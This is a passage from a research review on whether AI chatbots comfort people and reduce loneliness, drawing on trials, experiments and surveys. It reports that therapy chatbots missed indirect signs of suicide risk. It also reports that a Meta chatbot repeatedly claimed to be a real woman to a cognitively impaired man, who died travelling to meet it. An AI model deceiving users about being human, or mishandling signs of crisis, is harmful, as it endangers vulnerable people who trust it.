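One difference is that staff supervised the chatbots in the trials. When Therabot gave an inappropriate reply, staff contacted the user to correct it. In the Kai trial, software flagged messages that suggested acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed them and could contact the student. The trials therefore measured the combined effect of the chatbot and its supervisors. Someone using ChatGPT at home has no clinician to correct a wrong reply and may have no way of knowing that the reply is wrong.

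The trial participants also differ from the people who use ChatGPT for support. The Kai trial excluded students with psychosis, acute suicidal thoughts or severe psychiatric conditions, and anyone already in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. ChatGPT doesn't screen its users this way, and people with severe distress seem especially likely to turn to it. Kuta and colleagues recorded no safety incidents, but with 104 people using chatbots for three weeks, they could easily have missed a harm that affects one user in several hundred.

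Purpose-built chatbots also give people a plan. Kai led students through morning and evening exercises, and ChatMind steered each conversation towards a small practical step. People using a general-purpose chatbot decide what to talk about and when to stop. This suits someone preparing for a difficult conversation, but may not suit someone who goes over the same fear every night.

These findings don't prove that general-purpose chatbots are worse. Companies replace their models often, and a newer one may give better replies than those tested in the 2024 and 2025 trials. But a newer model needs its own evidence, particularly on how it responds to people in danger.

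### Failures in a crisis

A chatbot can respond well to an open statement about suicide and still miss a hint. Gilbert cites Stanford University research in which popular therapy chatbots sometimes failed to recognise indirect signs of suicide risk. After a user had disclosed distress, they literally answered factual questions that should have raised concern. A human listener would be more likely to connect the question with the distress, though people also miss such hints.

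More than a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress, according to OpenAI data cited by Diel and colleagues. Even a low failure rate could therefore affect many people.

Families in the United States have sued OpenAI and the company behind Character.AI, alleging that chatbots contributed to their relatives' suicides. These allegations are not proof, and even a proven case would not show how often chatbots fail in this way or how often they persuade someone to call for help.

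The charity Mind received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but between January and July of that year they made up nearly 10% of all safeguarding concerns reported to it. Some of the rise may be because staff and callers were paying more attention to AI, and Mind does not say how many cases there were.

A chatbot can also do harm by making someone less likely to seek help. In the King's survey, 21% of people who had used AI for health advice had decided against seeing a professional because of something a chatbot said. Many of those decisions may have been right, since plenty of worries need no treatment, but 76% said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice.

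To find out how often chatbots fail people in a crisis, independent researchers would need companies to share a random sample of conversations that showed signs of danger. Clinicians could then judge the chatbot's replies without knowing what happened to the user afterwards. Companies rarely know whether the person got help, so the researchers would also need users' permission to link the conversations to their health records.

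## Why do people value a machine's sympathy less than a person's?

People value a sympathetic message less when they learn that a machine wrote it, even if every word stays the same. In experiments, the loss ranges from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation. It tends to be smallest when the message shows understanding of someone's problem, and larger when it expresses shared feelings or care. This may be part of the reason older people accept reminders from a machine more readily than condolences, since a reminder to take a tablet works whether or not the sender cares.

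### One message, two labels

Researchers call this loss the AI label effect. To measure it, they have to separate who wrote a message from who the reader thinks wrote it. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak of the University of Southern California did this in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply written by either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another person. The researchers told them, sometimes falsely, that the reply came from an AI or from a person.

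USC (2024) found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. The two effects were similar in size, so an AI reply labelled as such did about as well as a human one. The label mattered less to people who already liked AI. The human replies came from untrained writers, not from counsellors or close friends.

Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues removed differences in the writing. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) summarises their nine studies of more than 6,000 people. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote back. GPT-4 actually wrote every reply, but people who thought a person had written theirs rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than people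 who thought an AI had. At that difference, a randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 60% of the time.

The result held up in a small replication. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment as a class project at Stanford, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Her 272 participants had a median age of 46.5, while Rubin's averaged 28. On average, they rated replies supposedly from a person 9.2 out of 10 and those labelled as AI 8.5, so they still found the replies very sympathetic when they knew a machine had written them. The gap of 0.47 standard deviations was larger than Rubin's, but with so few people that could easily be chance.

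Zhao also asked about different parts of empathy. The label did not reliably affect whether a reply seemed to understand the participant's feelings, but it lowered ratings for sharing those feelings and for caring. Rubin's team found the same pattern in later studies, though not in their first. This fits earlier research, cited by Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), that people see AI as unable to feel or care.

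General distrust of AI probably plays a part too. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human using AI. They rated the "human" advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic and 0.28 more reliable than the "AI" advice. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand. Advice labelled as coming from a human using AI was rated no higher than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone, so patients may give a doctor much less credit for a kind letter if they know ChatGPT polished it.

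### Why a reply can rate higher unsigned and lower signed

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. People wrote some of the advice and GPT-4 wrote some, but the authorship labels did not depend on who had actually written it. The table shows average ratings of overall quality, from 1 to 5.

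| Actual author | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

When people didn't know who had written the advice, they rated GPT-4's almost half a point higher than the humans'. Naming GPT-4 as the author lowered its rating by 0.17 points, but it still scored higher than the human advice.

Festor and colleagues concluded that the label had no reliable effect in this experiment, which seems to contradict Rubin's findings. But they used a strict statistical threshold, and the result for overall quality would have passed the usual one. Average ratings were also lower under the AI label than the human label on all four questions, for both sets of texts. In a second experiment with 500 people, every page repeated the label beside an icon of a person or a robot. This time the AI label clearly lowered ratings of overall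 quality (by 0.26 standard deviations) and of how far the author seemed to share the friend's feelings (by 0.21).

People may also discount a machine's sympathy less when they judge a message meant for someone else. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 outside readers compared replies to other people's experiences. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate than the human ones, even those from trained crisis responders, and telling them who had written each reply did not reverse the result. A widow who receives a letter of condolence has more reason to care who sent it than an outside reader does.

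AI replies start out ahead of human ones partly because they follow a formula people like. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, cite a review that puts the lead at 0.54 standard deviations across 19 comparisons. They sorted supportive writing into ten tactics, such as restating what someone has said, telling them their feelings are normal, giving advice and sharing a similar experience. In their first study, about 90% of AI replies contained the same sequence, restating and validating the person's feelings before moving on to advice or information, compared with 61% of human replies.

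None of the models' replies in that study included a personal experience, whereas 68% of the Reddit users in the second study described one. A widower who writes that he couldn't open his wife's wardrobe for a year has lived through bereavement himself, even if he expresses it clumsily.

A stock expression of sympathy that works well once might grate on somebody who hears it every night. Many of the 23 studies that Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues reviewed in *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026) were short and included little on loneliness, according to APS Observer's *Teaching* column. The evidence is therefore mostly about first impressions.

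### Whom people choose

Outside an experiment, people usually decide whom to turn to before they see a reply. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gave participants that choice in four studies, always with honest labels. In the first three, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, then took a reply from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In the fourth, they described six situations from their own lives and said who should answer each.

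The table's last column shows how much higher people rated the AI replies on a seven-point scale. The ratings are of how heard people felt, except in the first study, which combined six ratings of the reply.

| Participants | People | Chose a human (%) | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online adults | 152 | 57 | 0.89 |
| Students | 196 | 58 | 0.84 |
| Students, with selected human replies | 195 | 62 | 0.21 |
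| Online adults, own situations | 148 | 58 | 0.26 |

People chose a human more often than an AI but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox, though the preference for humans was mild, and about a quarter of people in the first and last studies chose AI most of the time. The AI's lead in ratings was much smaller in the third study, where the human replies came from trained responders or from writers whose work had been rated highly before.

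The ratings have a weakness: participants saw an AI reply only when they had asked for one, so the scores leave out the times when they did not want to hear from a machine.

The human writers in these studies were all strangers to the participants. In the Elon University survey, social users of AI preferred friends and family to AI by a much wider margin. The studies' participants had average ages ranging from 19 to 38, so the results can't show whether a lonely 80-year-old would make the same choice.

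In one of Rubin's experiments, 40% of participants said they would wait up to two years for a human reply, Nautilus reports. Few people would probably wait that long for a stranger's note about a bad week, but the answer suggests that they want something from a person besides well-chosen words.

### Warm, but not human

The Ami Chat study from Singapore helps separate warmth from human-likeness. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried the chatbot, which speaks through a cartoon of a friendly Singaporean woman. They then said how willing they were to use a social chatbot in daily life.

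The researchers started with factors that usually predict whether older people accept a technology, such as their health and their confidence in using it. They then added three social factors: how human the chatbot seemed, how authentic it seemed (whether its replies felt genuine and responsive), and how much the interaction resembled a chat with a friend. The usual factors explained 26% of the variation in willingness to accept the chatbot, and the social factors explained a further 27%, according to 凤凰网's *研究发现：老年群体更看重AI陪伴聊天机器人的真实感* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

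People who found Ami Chat more authentic or felt closer to it tended to be more willing to use it. Among people who felt equally close to it, those who thought it seemed more human tended to be less willing. Yow Wei Quin, the psychologist who led the study, said people may want a chatbot that interacts well "but not chatbots that pretend to be people".

An earlier study by the same team, *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern among 32 people aged 66 to 85 who talked to Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. The coefficient was 1.30 for closeness and −0.65 for human-likeness. If these are standardised, as such figures usually are, a value above 1 suggests that the factors overlap heavily, and 32 people are too few to separate them well.

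The larger study is better evidence, but it too recorded opinions after a single session. It also did not compare a more human Ami Chat with a less human one, so it cannot show that replacing the cartoon woman with a cartoon robot would attract more users.

Sou and colleagues' participants did not dismiss a machine's sympathy. Their overall attitude to the chatbot Ami Chat depended mainly on how empathic they found it, and those who found it more empathic also felt closer to it. They may have wanted one that was kind without acting as if it were somebody's daughter.

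### Does sympathy have to cost something?

One explanation for the label effect is that people value sympathy partly because giving it requires some sacrifice. A friend who listens to a long account of a hospital appointment gives up an evening. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* makes this argument and contrasts the friend with a chatbot, which gives up nothing.

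Perry, who worked on Rubin's experiments, has developed the idea in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026). She proposes that sympathy changes what people expect from a relationship, including how close it is and how committed the other person will be. Sympathy does this less well when it is automated or takes little effort. A neighbour who comes round after a funeral is probably someone you could ring when the boiler breaks down, but kind words from a chatbot are no guide to who would come. This would help explain why an agent's kind messages may not leave someone believing that help would come if they needed it.

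In all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. This does not fit the simplest version of the argument, that AI sympathy seems worthless because it seems effortless. Some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, since the question about effort makes little sense otherwise. Perceived effort still mattered. In the second study, each extra point of it was associated with 1.09 more points of feeling heard for human replies and 0.72 for AI replies. People seem to value human effort more, but they did not see much of it in the average stranger's reply.

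Perry's version is harder to test with these experiments because the participants had no reason to expect further contact with the writer. They rated a reply more highly when they thought a stranger had written it rather than a machine, even though neither kind of reply promised practical help. Perhaps people are so used to treating sympathy as a sign of commitment that they do so even when it cannot be one. A better test would involve people who will meet again, such as neighbours or members of the same church.

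Inzlicht, Cameron and others disagree, arguing that whether the recipient feels cared for matters more than whether the sympathy is "real". People tire of giving sympathy, and some people have nobody to give them any. A woman who calms down after a kind exchange with a machine at three in the morning and gets some sleep has benefited, whether or not the machine felt anything.

Comfort depends partly on belief. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* compares AI empathy to a placebo, which can bring real relief because of what the patient believes about it. If comfort were all that mattered, the best chatbot might be one that convinced lonely people it was human.

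### Deception

Philosophers worried about artificial companionship long before ChatGPT. Robert Sparrow argued that a companion robot gives people a sense of companionship only by deceiving them about its lack of feelings, according to *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company* by Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues. In 2006, he and Linda Sparrow made a similar argument about the care of older people. They held that robots could not meet people's emotional needs and that replacing real social contact with imitations was unethical.

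Amanda and Noel Sharkey took a less absolute position in 2012. The risks they saw in robot care included deceiving older people, treating them like children and reducing their human contact, but they thought that careful use of robots could also make people more independent and give them more chances to socialise. On their view, a robot that helps a woman get to choir practice might be worth having even if she has become foolishly fond of it.

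Sparrow's argument is weaker when people know they are talking to a machine. Coghlan and colleagues describe earlier research suggesting that older people who "give in to the fiction" of a robot pet can form an emotional connection with it. Readers cry over characters they know are fictional. Zhao's participants also gave high ratings to sympathy they knew came from an AI. Sparrow could reply that feeling cared for by a chatbot is still a mistake if the chatbot doesn't care, even for someone who can explain how it works. The disagreement is about whether kind words can comfort someone who doesn't believe there is any care behind them.

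The argument is much stronger when a person cannot remember that they are talking to a machine. In August 2025, Reuters reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" sent him flirtatious messages on Facebook Messenger, repeatedly told him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and later died of his injuries. The chat carried a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen.

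The death shows that a label protects someone only if they notice it, understand it and remember it when the chatbot claims otherwise, though a single case is little evidence of how often chatbots mislead people. Even healthy adults can miss a label. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, 103 of 616 people failed a check on their instructions, although every page had stated who supposedly wrote the advice.

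The Oregon survey's dementia question, in which a caregiver allowed the false belief, made most people uncomfortable. Wongbandue's false belief came from the chatbot itself, and no carer had decided that it would be good for him.

### Dignity

A machine can offend someone's dignity without deceiving them. A retired engineer who receives a furry robot dog knows it is a machine, and may be insulted that his family thought it was an adequate substitute for a visit.

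Coghlan and colleagues looked for such objections by showing short videos of three robots to 16 Australians aged 65 to 89 who lived alone. The robots were ElliQ, a small toy-like vehicle called Vector, and a robot dog called Biscuit. Some participants found aspects of the designs patronising. They also worried about losing skills and control over their lives, though their preferences varied widely. The researchers point out that choosing one's company is itself important to wellbeing, and that designers of robots for older people have tended to overlook this. For example, someone who would happily ask a robot for a weather forecast may be annoyed if it suggests a walk uninvited.

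The videos showed the robots at their best, and two were much like advertisements, so poor presentation is unlikely to explain the objections to them. But nobody in the study lived with a robot, and some participants might have grown to like one if they had.

Research in Israel, which Coghlan and colleagues also describe, found that older people rejected robots that pretended to be friends or pets. The researchers recommended that robots for people without cognitive impairment should mainly provide help, play or services, with companionship as a secondary function. This would let someone enjoy a robot's company without accepting it as a replacement for a friend. Ethicists disagree about how serious the threat to dignity is, and some think it is exaggerated or that careful design can manage it.

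### When being a machine is the attraction

Some people turn to a chatbot because no person is listening. Older users in Shi and colleagues' interviews did so to save face. A man caring for his wife may sometimes wish it were all over. He might tell a chatbot because it won't be shocked, repeat it to his family or treat him differently afterwards.

Perry's argument also helps explain this. If sympathy between people creates expectations about the relationship, accepting it can leave someone feeling that they owe something or have asked for too much, whereas a chatbot's sympathy creates no such obligation. Ong, in the Association for Psychological Science's article, describes AI as "always available", "never tired" and "always patient". Relatives are unlikely to be all of these when they have heard about the same quarrel several times in a week.

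People who like talking to a machine for these reasons may not want it to sound sympathetic. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for stress, one participant complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". That participant might have been happier with a chatbot that listened and asked a sensible question without expressing sympathy. Another participant knew a message was automated but still found it "kind".

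## Does talking to an AI make people less lonely?

Talking to a friendly chatbot for fifteen minutes makes people feel slightly less lonely, about as much as talking to a stranger for the same time. The relief seems to wear off by the next day. In trials of two and three weeks, chatting every day did no more for loneliness than keeping a one-sentence diary or playing word games. Over a year, people who used chatbots more also tended to feel a little more isolated later. In several small studies, older people with smart speakers or robots reported feeling less lonely, but many of these studies had no comparison group, and calls to relatives may explain part of the improvement.

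### Fifteen minutes to a week

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. One group talked to Jessie, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3, and knew it was an AI. A second group talked to Jessie but thought it was a person. The other three groups talked to another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. All five groups answered the UCLA-3 loneliness questions before and after, on a scale from 0 to 100.

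| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, known to be an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot, mistaken for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Talking to Jessie reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger. Both reduced it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be roughly a third of a point on the usual 3-to-9 scoring of UCLA-3. The evidence that Jessie helped more than YouTube is weaker than the paper suggests, because with so few people in each group, the gap between 6.8 and 3.1 points could easily be due to chance.

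People who mistook Jessie for a person improved most, which is consistent with the AI label effect. But they were also lonelier at the start, and the researchers excluded the 63% who realized Jessie was an AI.

Participants had also predicted how lonely and disconnected they would feel afterwards. Those who were about to talk to the AI expected a score of 43.6 but ended up at 34.5. The Oregon panel's forecasts about talking companions may therefore have been too pessimistic. However, people underestimated YouTube by almost as much (8 points, compared with 9 for the chatbot), while their predictions about talking to a person were roughly right. They may underrate things they do alone at a screen. A year later, when ChatGPT was much better known, the gap between prediction and result had almost gone. One group predicted that each chat would lower their loneliness by 4.4 points, and the average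 drop among people who chatted was 5.9.

That second figure comes from a week-long experiment in April 2024. For 15 minutes a day, 314 people talked to a new version of Jessie, which ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. Another 362 people only answered the loneliness questions. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, with the biggest drop on the first day. After chatting, people were clearly less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days.

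The relief did not build up, though. Before their daily chat, Jessie's users scored 36.6 on average over the week. The comparison group scored 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. So when users came back for their next conversation, they were about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. The abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the result better than the title does, as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

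De Freitas and colleagues then looked for the cause of the relief by giving each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots based on GPT-4. Jessie was warm and chatty, a formal assistant would help with anything but offered no emotional responses, and a limited chatbot could only do arithmetic, unit conversions and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change reliably with the limited chatbot. On a 100-point scale of how heard people felt, Jessie scored 71, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12.

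Feeling heard accounted for more of Jessie's advantage than how competent people thought it was. This is only suggestive, because people rated Jessie and their own loneliness at the same time, and those who already felt better may have rated Jessie more generously. The difference between the chatbots is firmer evidence, because people were randomly assigned to them. People may well prefer practical help, as the surveys consistently suggest, but a chatbot that focused on it reduced loneliness much less, at least over 15 minutes.

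People who feel heard by a chatbot may still not feel known. Nicholas Epley, a psychologist, told Fortune (2026) that newer data suggest talking to a chatbot does not make people feel known by someone, and so creates no meaningful connection.

### Two weeks with a student or a chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether moments of relief from loneliness add up over time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes their randomised trial of 296 students in their first semester, when many have left their friends behind and not yet made new ones. Every day for two weeks, the students either texted another first-year student they did not know, chatted with an AI called Sam or wrote one sentence about their day. The researchers designed Sam to listen, sympathise and remember what students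 told it, as an ideal friend would.

Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for both the chatbot and the diary, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Li had expected Sam to do about as well as a random student, as she explained in an interview with Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*

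Talking to Sam did leave students in a less negative mood than writing in the diary, which fits the results from the shorter experiments. Li compares Sam to a "digital painkiller" that dulls the feeling for a while but doesn't reduce the loneliness.

The comparison may have been unfair to Sam. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the paired students had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Each of them therefore knew that the other was a real person on the same campus, and could put a face to the messages. They might have got less out of texting if they had never met.

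But the meeting affects only the comparison between Sam and a person. The students who wrote in the diary met nobody either, and Sam's users did no better than they did. The diary is the relevant comparison for judging whether the chatbot reduced loneliness.

A more serious limitation is that most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so their loneliness scores had little room to fall. The students who texted each other did improve from the same starting point, but the result may not hold for someone who has hardly spoken to anyone in months.

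Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed. A better model might have worked, but a lack of empathy does not seem to have been the problem. When the researchers analysed about 2,000 daily conversations, they found that Sam expressed more empathy than the students did, and that the students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to look after someone else, which Weiss called the "opportunity for nurturance". The analysis fits that idea but can't confirm it, because a fellow student differs from a chatbot in many other ways. For example, she may be having the same trouble with her own roommate, or she can invite you to a games night.

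The researchers left the chat rooms open for another week to see who would return. A third of the human pairs carried on, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the diary writers. About a third of the students paired with a person also swapped contact details.

These friendships started only because the researchers introduced the students. Fisher concludes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that people make better companions than bots, but only if somebody asks them to turn up. A widow who has nobody to arrange this for her may have to choose between a chatbot and a diary.

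### Three weeks to five months

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found no overall benefit. In the trial, 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. By the end, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

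The average may hide differences between people. Those who especially wanted to connect with others were more likely to see the companion as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their interactions with other people. This is weaker evidence than the null result because it comes from comparing people within the chatbot group who already differed.

One longer study suggests the opposite. Hedrih (2025) describes research on severely lonely Chinese students, some of whom used Replika while others relied on standard psychological support activities. Loneliness fell more among the Replika users after one, three and five months, and they also became less socially anxious. The comparison with the other students matters because very lonely people often improve anyway.

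Severity could explain why these students gained and the Canadian ones did not. A chatbot may help most when there is the most loneliness to relieve, or it may have given anxious students the confidence to talk to other people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn recommends chatbots to people deprived of company as she would recommend crisps to someone who is starving and has nothing else to eat. She still doesn't know whether chatbots help severely lonely people or isolate them further, and thinks researchers urgently need to find out.

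### A year of ordinary use

The longest study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months, without assigning anyone to use or avoid chatbots. Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially, for example for regular conversation, company or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. At any one time, between 26% and 30% were using chatbots in these ways, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

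People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size.

A single survey could not have shown whether chatbot use leads to isolation or the reverse. Repeated surveys let researchers test whether people whose chatbot use had risen by April were more isolated in August, after allowing for how isolated they already were in April. The order matters, since isolation in August cannot have caused chatbot use in April. Tracking changes over time also accounts for some of the lasting differences between people, such as shyness, that might make someone both lonely and fond of chatbots.

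Even when chatbot use comes before loneliness, it may not be the cause. For example, a woman might start confiding in ChatGPT in the spring, when she learns that her daughter is moving abroad, and feel lonely in the summer because her daughter has left. Folk and Dunn accounted for some major life events, including moving house, break-ups and becoming a parent, but no questionnaire can cover everything that goes wrong in a year. For this reason, Folk cautions against calling the result a spiral.

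Chatbot use predicted later isolation only when the researchers measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not predict a loss of connection. Dunn's explanation is that feelings of isolation come and go, while people's sense of how connected they are is much more stable. The single-question result could also be a fluke. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

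If chatbots do make people lonelier, the most likely reason is that they take the place of human contact. Folk thinks people may be talking to an AI when they could have had a more rewarding conversation with a person. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained AI companionship to less human contact and, as a result, lower wellbeing.

Most chatbot users report no change in how lonely they feel. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a poll of 496 American adults, 45% said chatbots had made no difference to their loneliness, 10% felt better, 5% felt worse and 40% had never used one. Excluding the people who had never used one, about 75% reported no change, 17% felt better and 8% felt worse.

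This is much more positive than the public expects, partly because most chatbot users are only looking things up. People are also poor judges of slow changes in themselves. Someone who feels better after every chat will probably say that chatbots help, even if she has seen a little less of her friends each month.

### Older people with an Amazon Echo

Participants averaged about 40 years old in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments and in the year-long study, and the UBC trial tested students. Dunn pointed out in UBC's announcement that students have plenty of opportunities to meet people, so AI companions might be more valuable to isolated older adults. The results for older people are more promising, but the evidence is much weaker.

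Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, gave Amazon Echo devices to 34 Americans aged 50 to 98 (average 77) who lived alone in independent living facilities. For 12 weeks, they were to spend at least half an hour a day on a set routine. They said good morning and goodnight to Alexa, asked it for jokes, riddles and the weather, played a guessing game, meditated, listened to music and called people they knew.

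On a scale from 1 to 4, average loneliness fell from 1.85 to 1.65, about a third of a standard deviation. Elsewhere the paper gives the average fall as 0.27, which does not match the 0.20 difference between these averages. Participants also felt they had slightly more support from other people.

Because everyone in the study had a device, we can't tell whether loneliness would have fallen without one. It may have, since the study began just after many American cities had relaxed their COVID-19 restrictions, when older people were presumably starting to see more of each other again.

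The researchers compared 18 people who had an Echo Dot, which has no screen, with 16 who had an Echo Show, which has a screen and can make video calls. Loneliness fell by a median of 0.45 points with the Echo Show and 0.15 with the Echo Dot. The researchers assigned the devices at random, but everyone in the same facility got the same one. Differences between facilities, such as how sociable mealtimes were, could therefore have made one device look better than it was.

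Some of the same researchers had earlier run an even smaller study, *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (Jones, Hanus and colleagues, 2021), which gave an Echo to 16 people aged 75 or over for eight weeks. They were less lonely after the first four weeks, according to *Technological innovations to address social isolation and loneliness in older adults*, and those who greeted the device in a friendly way tended to improve more.

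Other favourable results have the same weakness. Older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, but they may have been less lonely to begin with. Most of the nearly 1,000 New Yorkers who tried ElliQ reported feeling less lonely (Fortune, 2025), but there was no comparison group.

### Robots

Researchers have studied robots for longer. *Friends from the Future* (Gasteiger, Loveys and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 29 studies of robots and on-screen characters for older people, mostly in retirement homes and long-term care. Most of the studies reported an improvement on at least one measure related to loneliness. Of the seven that tracked loneliness with a version of the UCLA scale, six found a significant fall.

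A count like this makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 29 studies had 632 participants in total, an average of 22 each, and 18 of the studies were observational. Many of the studies did not require participants to be lonely when they joined. A study with several measures is also more likely to find an improvement on at least one, and small studies that find no effect often go unpublished.

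The most studied of the robots was Paro, a furry robotic seal that cannot talk. Stroking Paro may cheer up a woman with dementia, but that is poor evidence that talking to a chatbot would.

The exception among the seven studies tested AlwaysOn, a companion closer to the kind of agent companies now sell, in the homes of older people who lived alone. It appeared either as a robot or as a character on a screen, and neither version reduced loneliness more than the control condition did. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and some participants said in interviews that AlwaysOn had been company for them. The interviews and the loneliness scores can both be right, since Sam's users also felt better after chatting without becoming less lonely.

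Reviews disagree about whether AI reduces loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite analyses in which robot pets did not significantly reduce loneliness, but also more promising studies with older adults. In *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, Zhang and Qin (2026) reviewed 32 more recent studies of technology for older people, without grading their quality. They note that earlier reviews of AI and loneliness had inconsistent findings, and that much research on digital support measures whether people like and can use a product, but not whether they become less lonely.

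Some participants in the studies that Gasteiger and colleagues reviewed were sad when the researchers took the robots away. A study that takes its last measurement before the robot is removed will not detect this sadness.

### Novelty, visits and calls

Novelty probably explains some of the early improvement. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, loneliness dropped most after the first chat, then by smaller, roughly equal amounts on each of the next six days, so novelty can't explain all of the momentary relief. Novelty is harder to rule out for the Echo, because the 12-week study measured loneliness only at the start and the end and can't show whether the benefit was growing or fading.

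Attention from researchers may also have made participants less lonely. Those in the 12-week study took a memory and thinking test before they began, and some needed help getting started with the device. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, loneliness also fell over the week among people who only answered a daily online questionnaire, and the researchers suggest that the daily check-in may have felt caring. If so, a visit from a researcher could surely reduce loneliness too.

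The video calls are the most interesting explanation because they were part of the treatment. In *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026), Jones describes a participant called Richard who used his Echo to video-call his niece, whom he had not seen for a long time. His face lit up when she answered. It would be odd to credit Alexa's conversation with any effect that call had on his loneliness.

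Calls with family are a plausible explanation for the improvement, though nobody has confirmed it. The greater improvement with video fits this explanation, but Jones and colleagues prefer a theory from research on learning, in which people take in more when they can both see and hear the information. They accept that faces and body language may also have played a part. People whose sense of support grew more also tended to become less lonely, which we would expect if the calls helped. But music was the most common activity, and the study did not separate people who called their families often from those who rarely did.

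The Echo may have worked as practical support. It helped Richard reach his niece, much as the participant in Singh and Martin-Hammond's workshop wanted an assistant to call John. In 41% of the studies Gasteiger and colleagues reviewed, robots also prompted people to interact with one another, perhaps because a robot in the lounge, such as a mechanical seal, gives people something to talk about. Dunn found that people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to then have it with the person concerned.

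MIT Media Lab's *Investigating how usage of chatbots for social and emotional purposes affects loneliness* describes a larger, month-long study of 225 people aged 65 and over. One of its aims is to find out whether chatbots complement human relationships or compete with them. That is a better question than whether people feel less lonely at the end, because a chatbot that encourages someone to ring her sister could produce the same loneliness score after four weeks as one she talks to instead.

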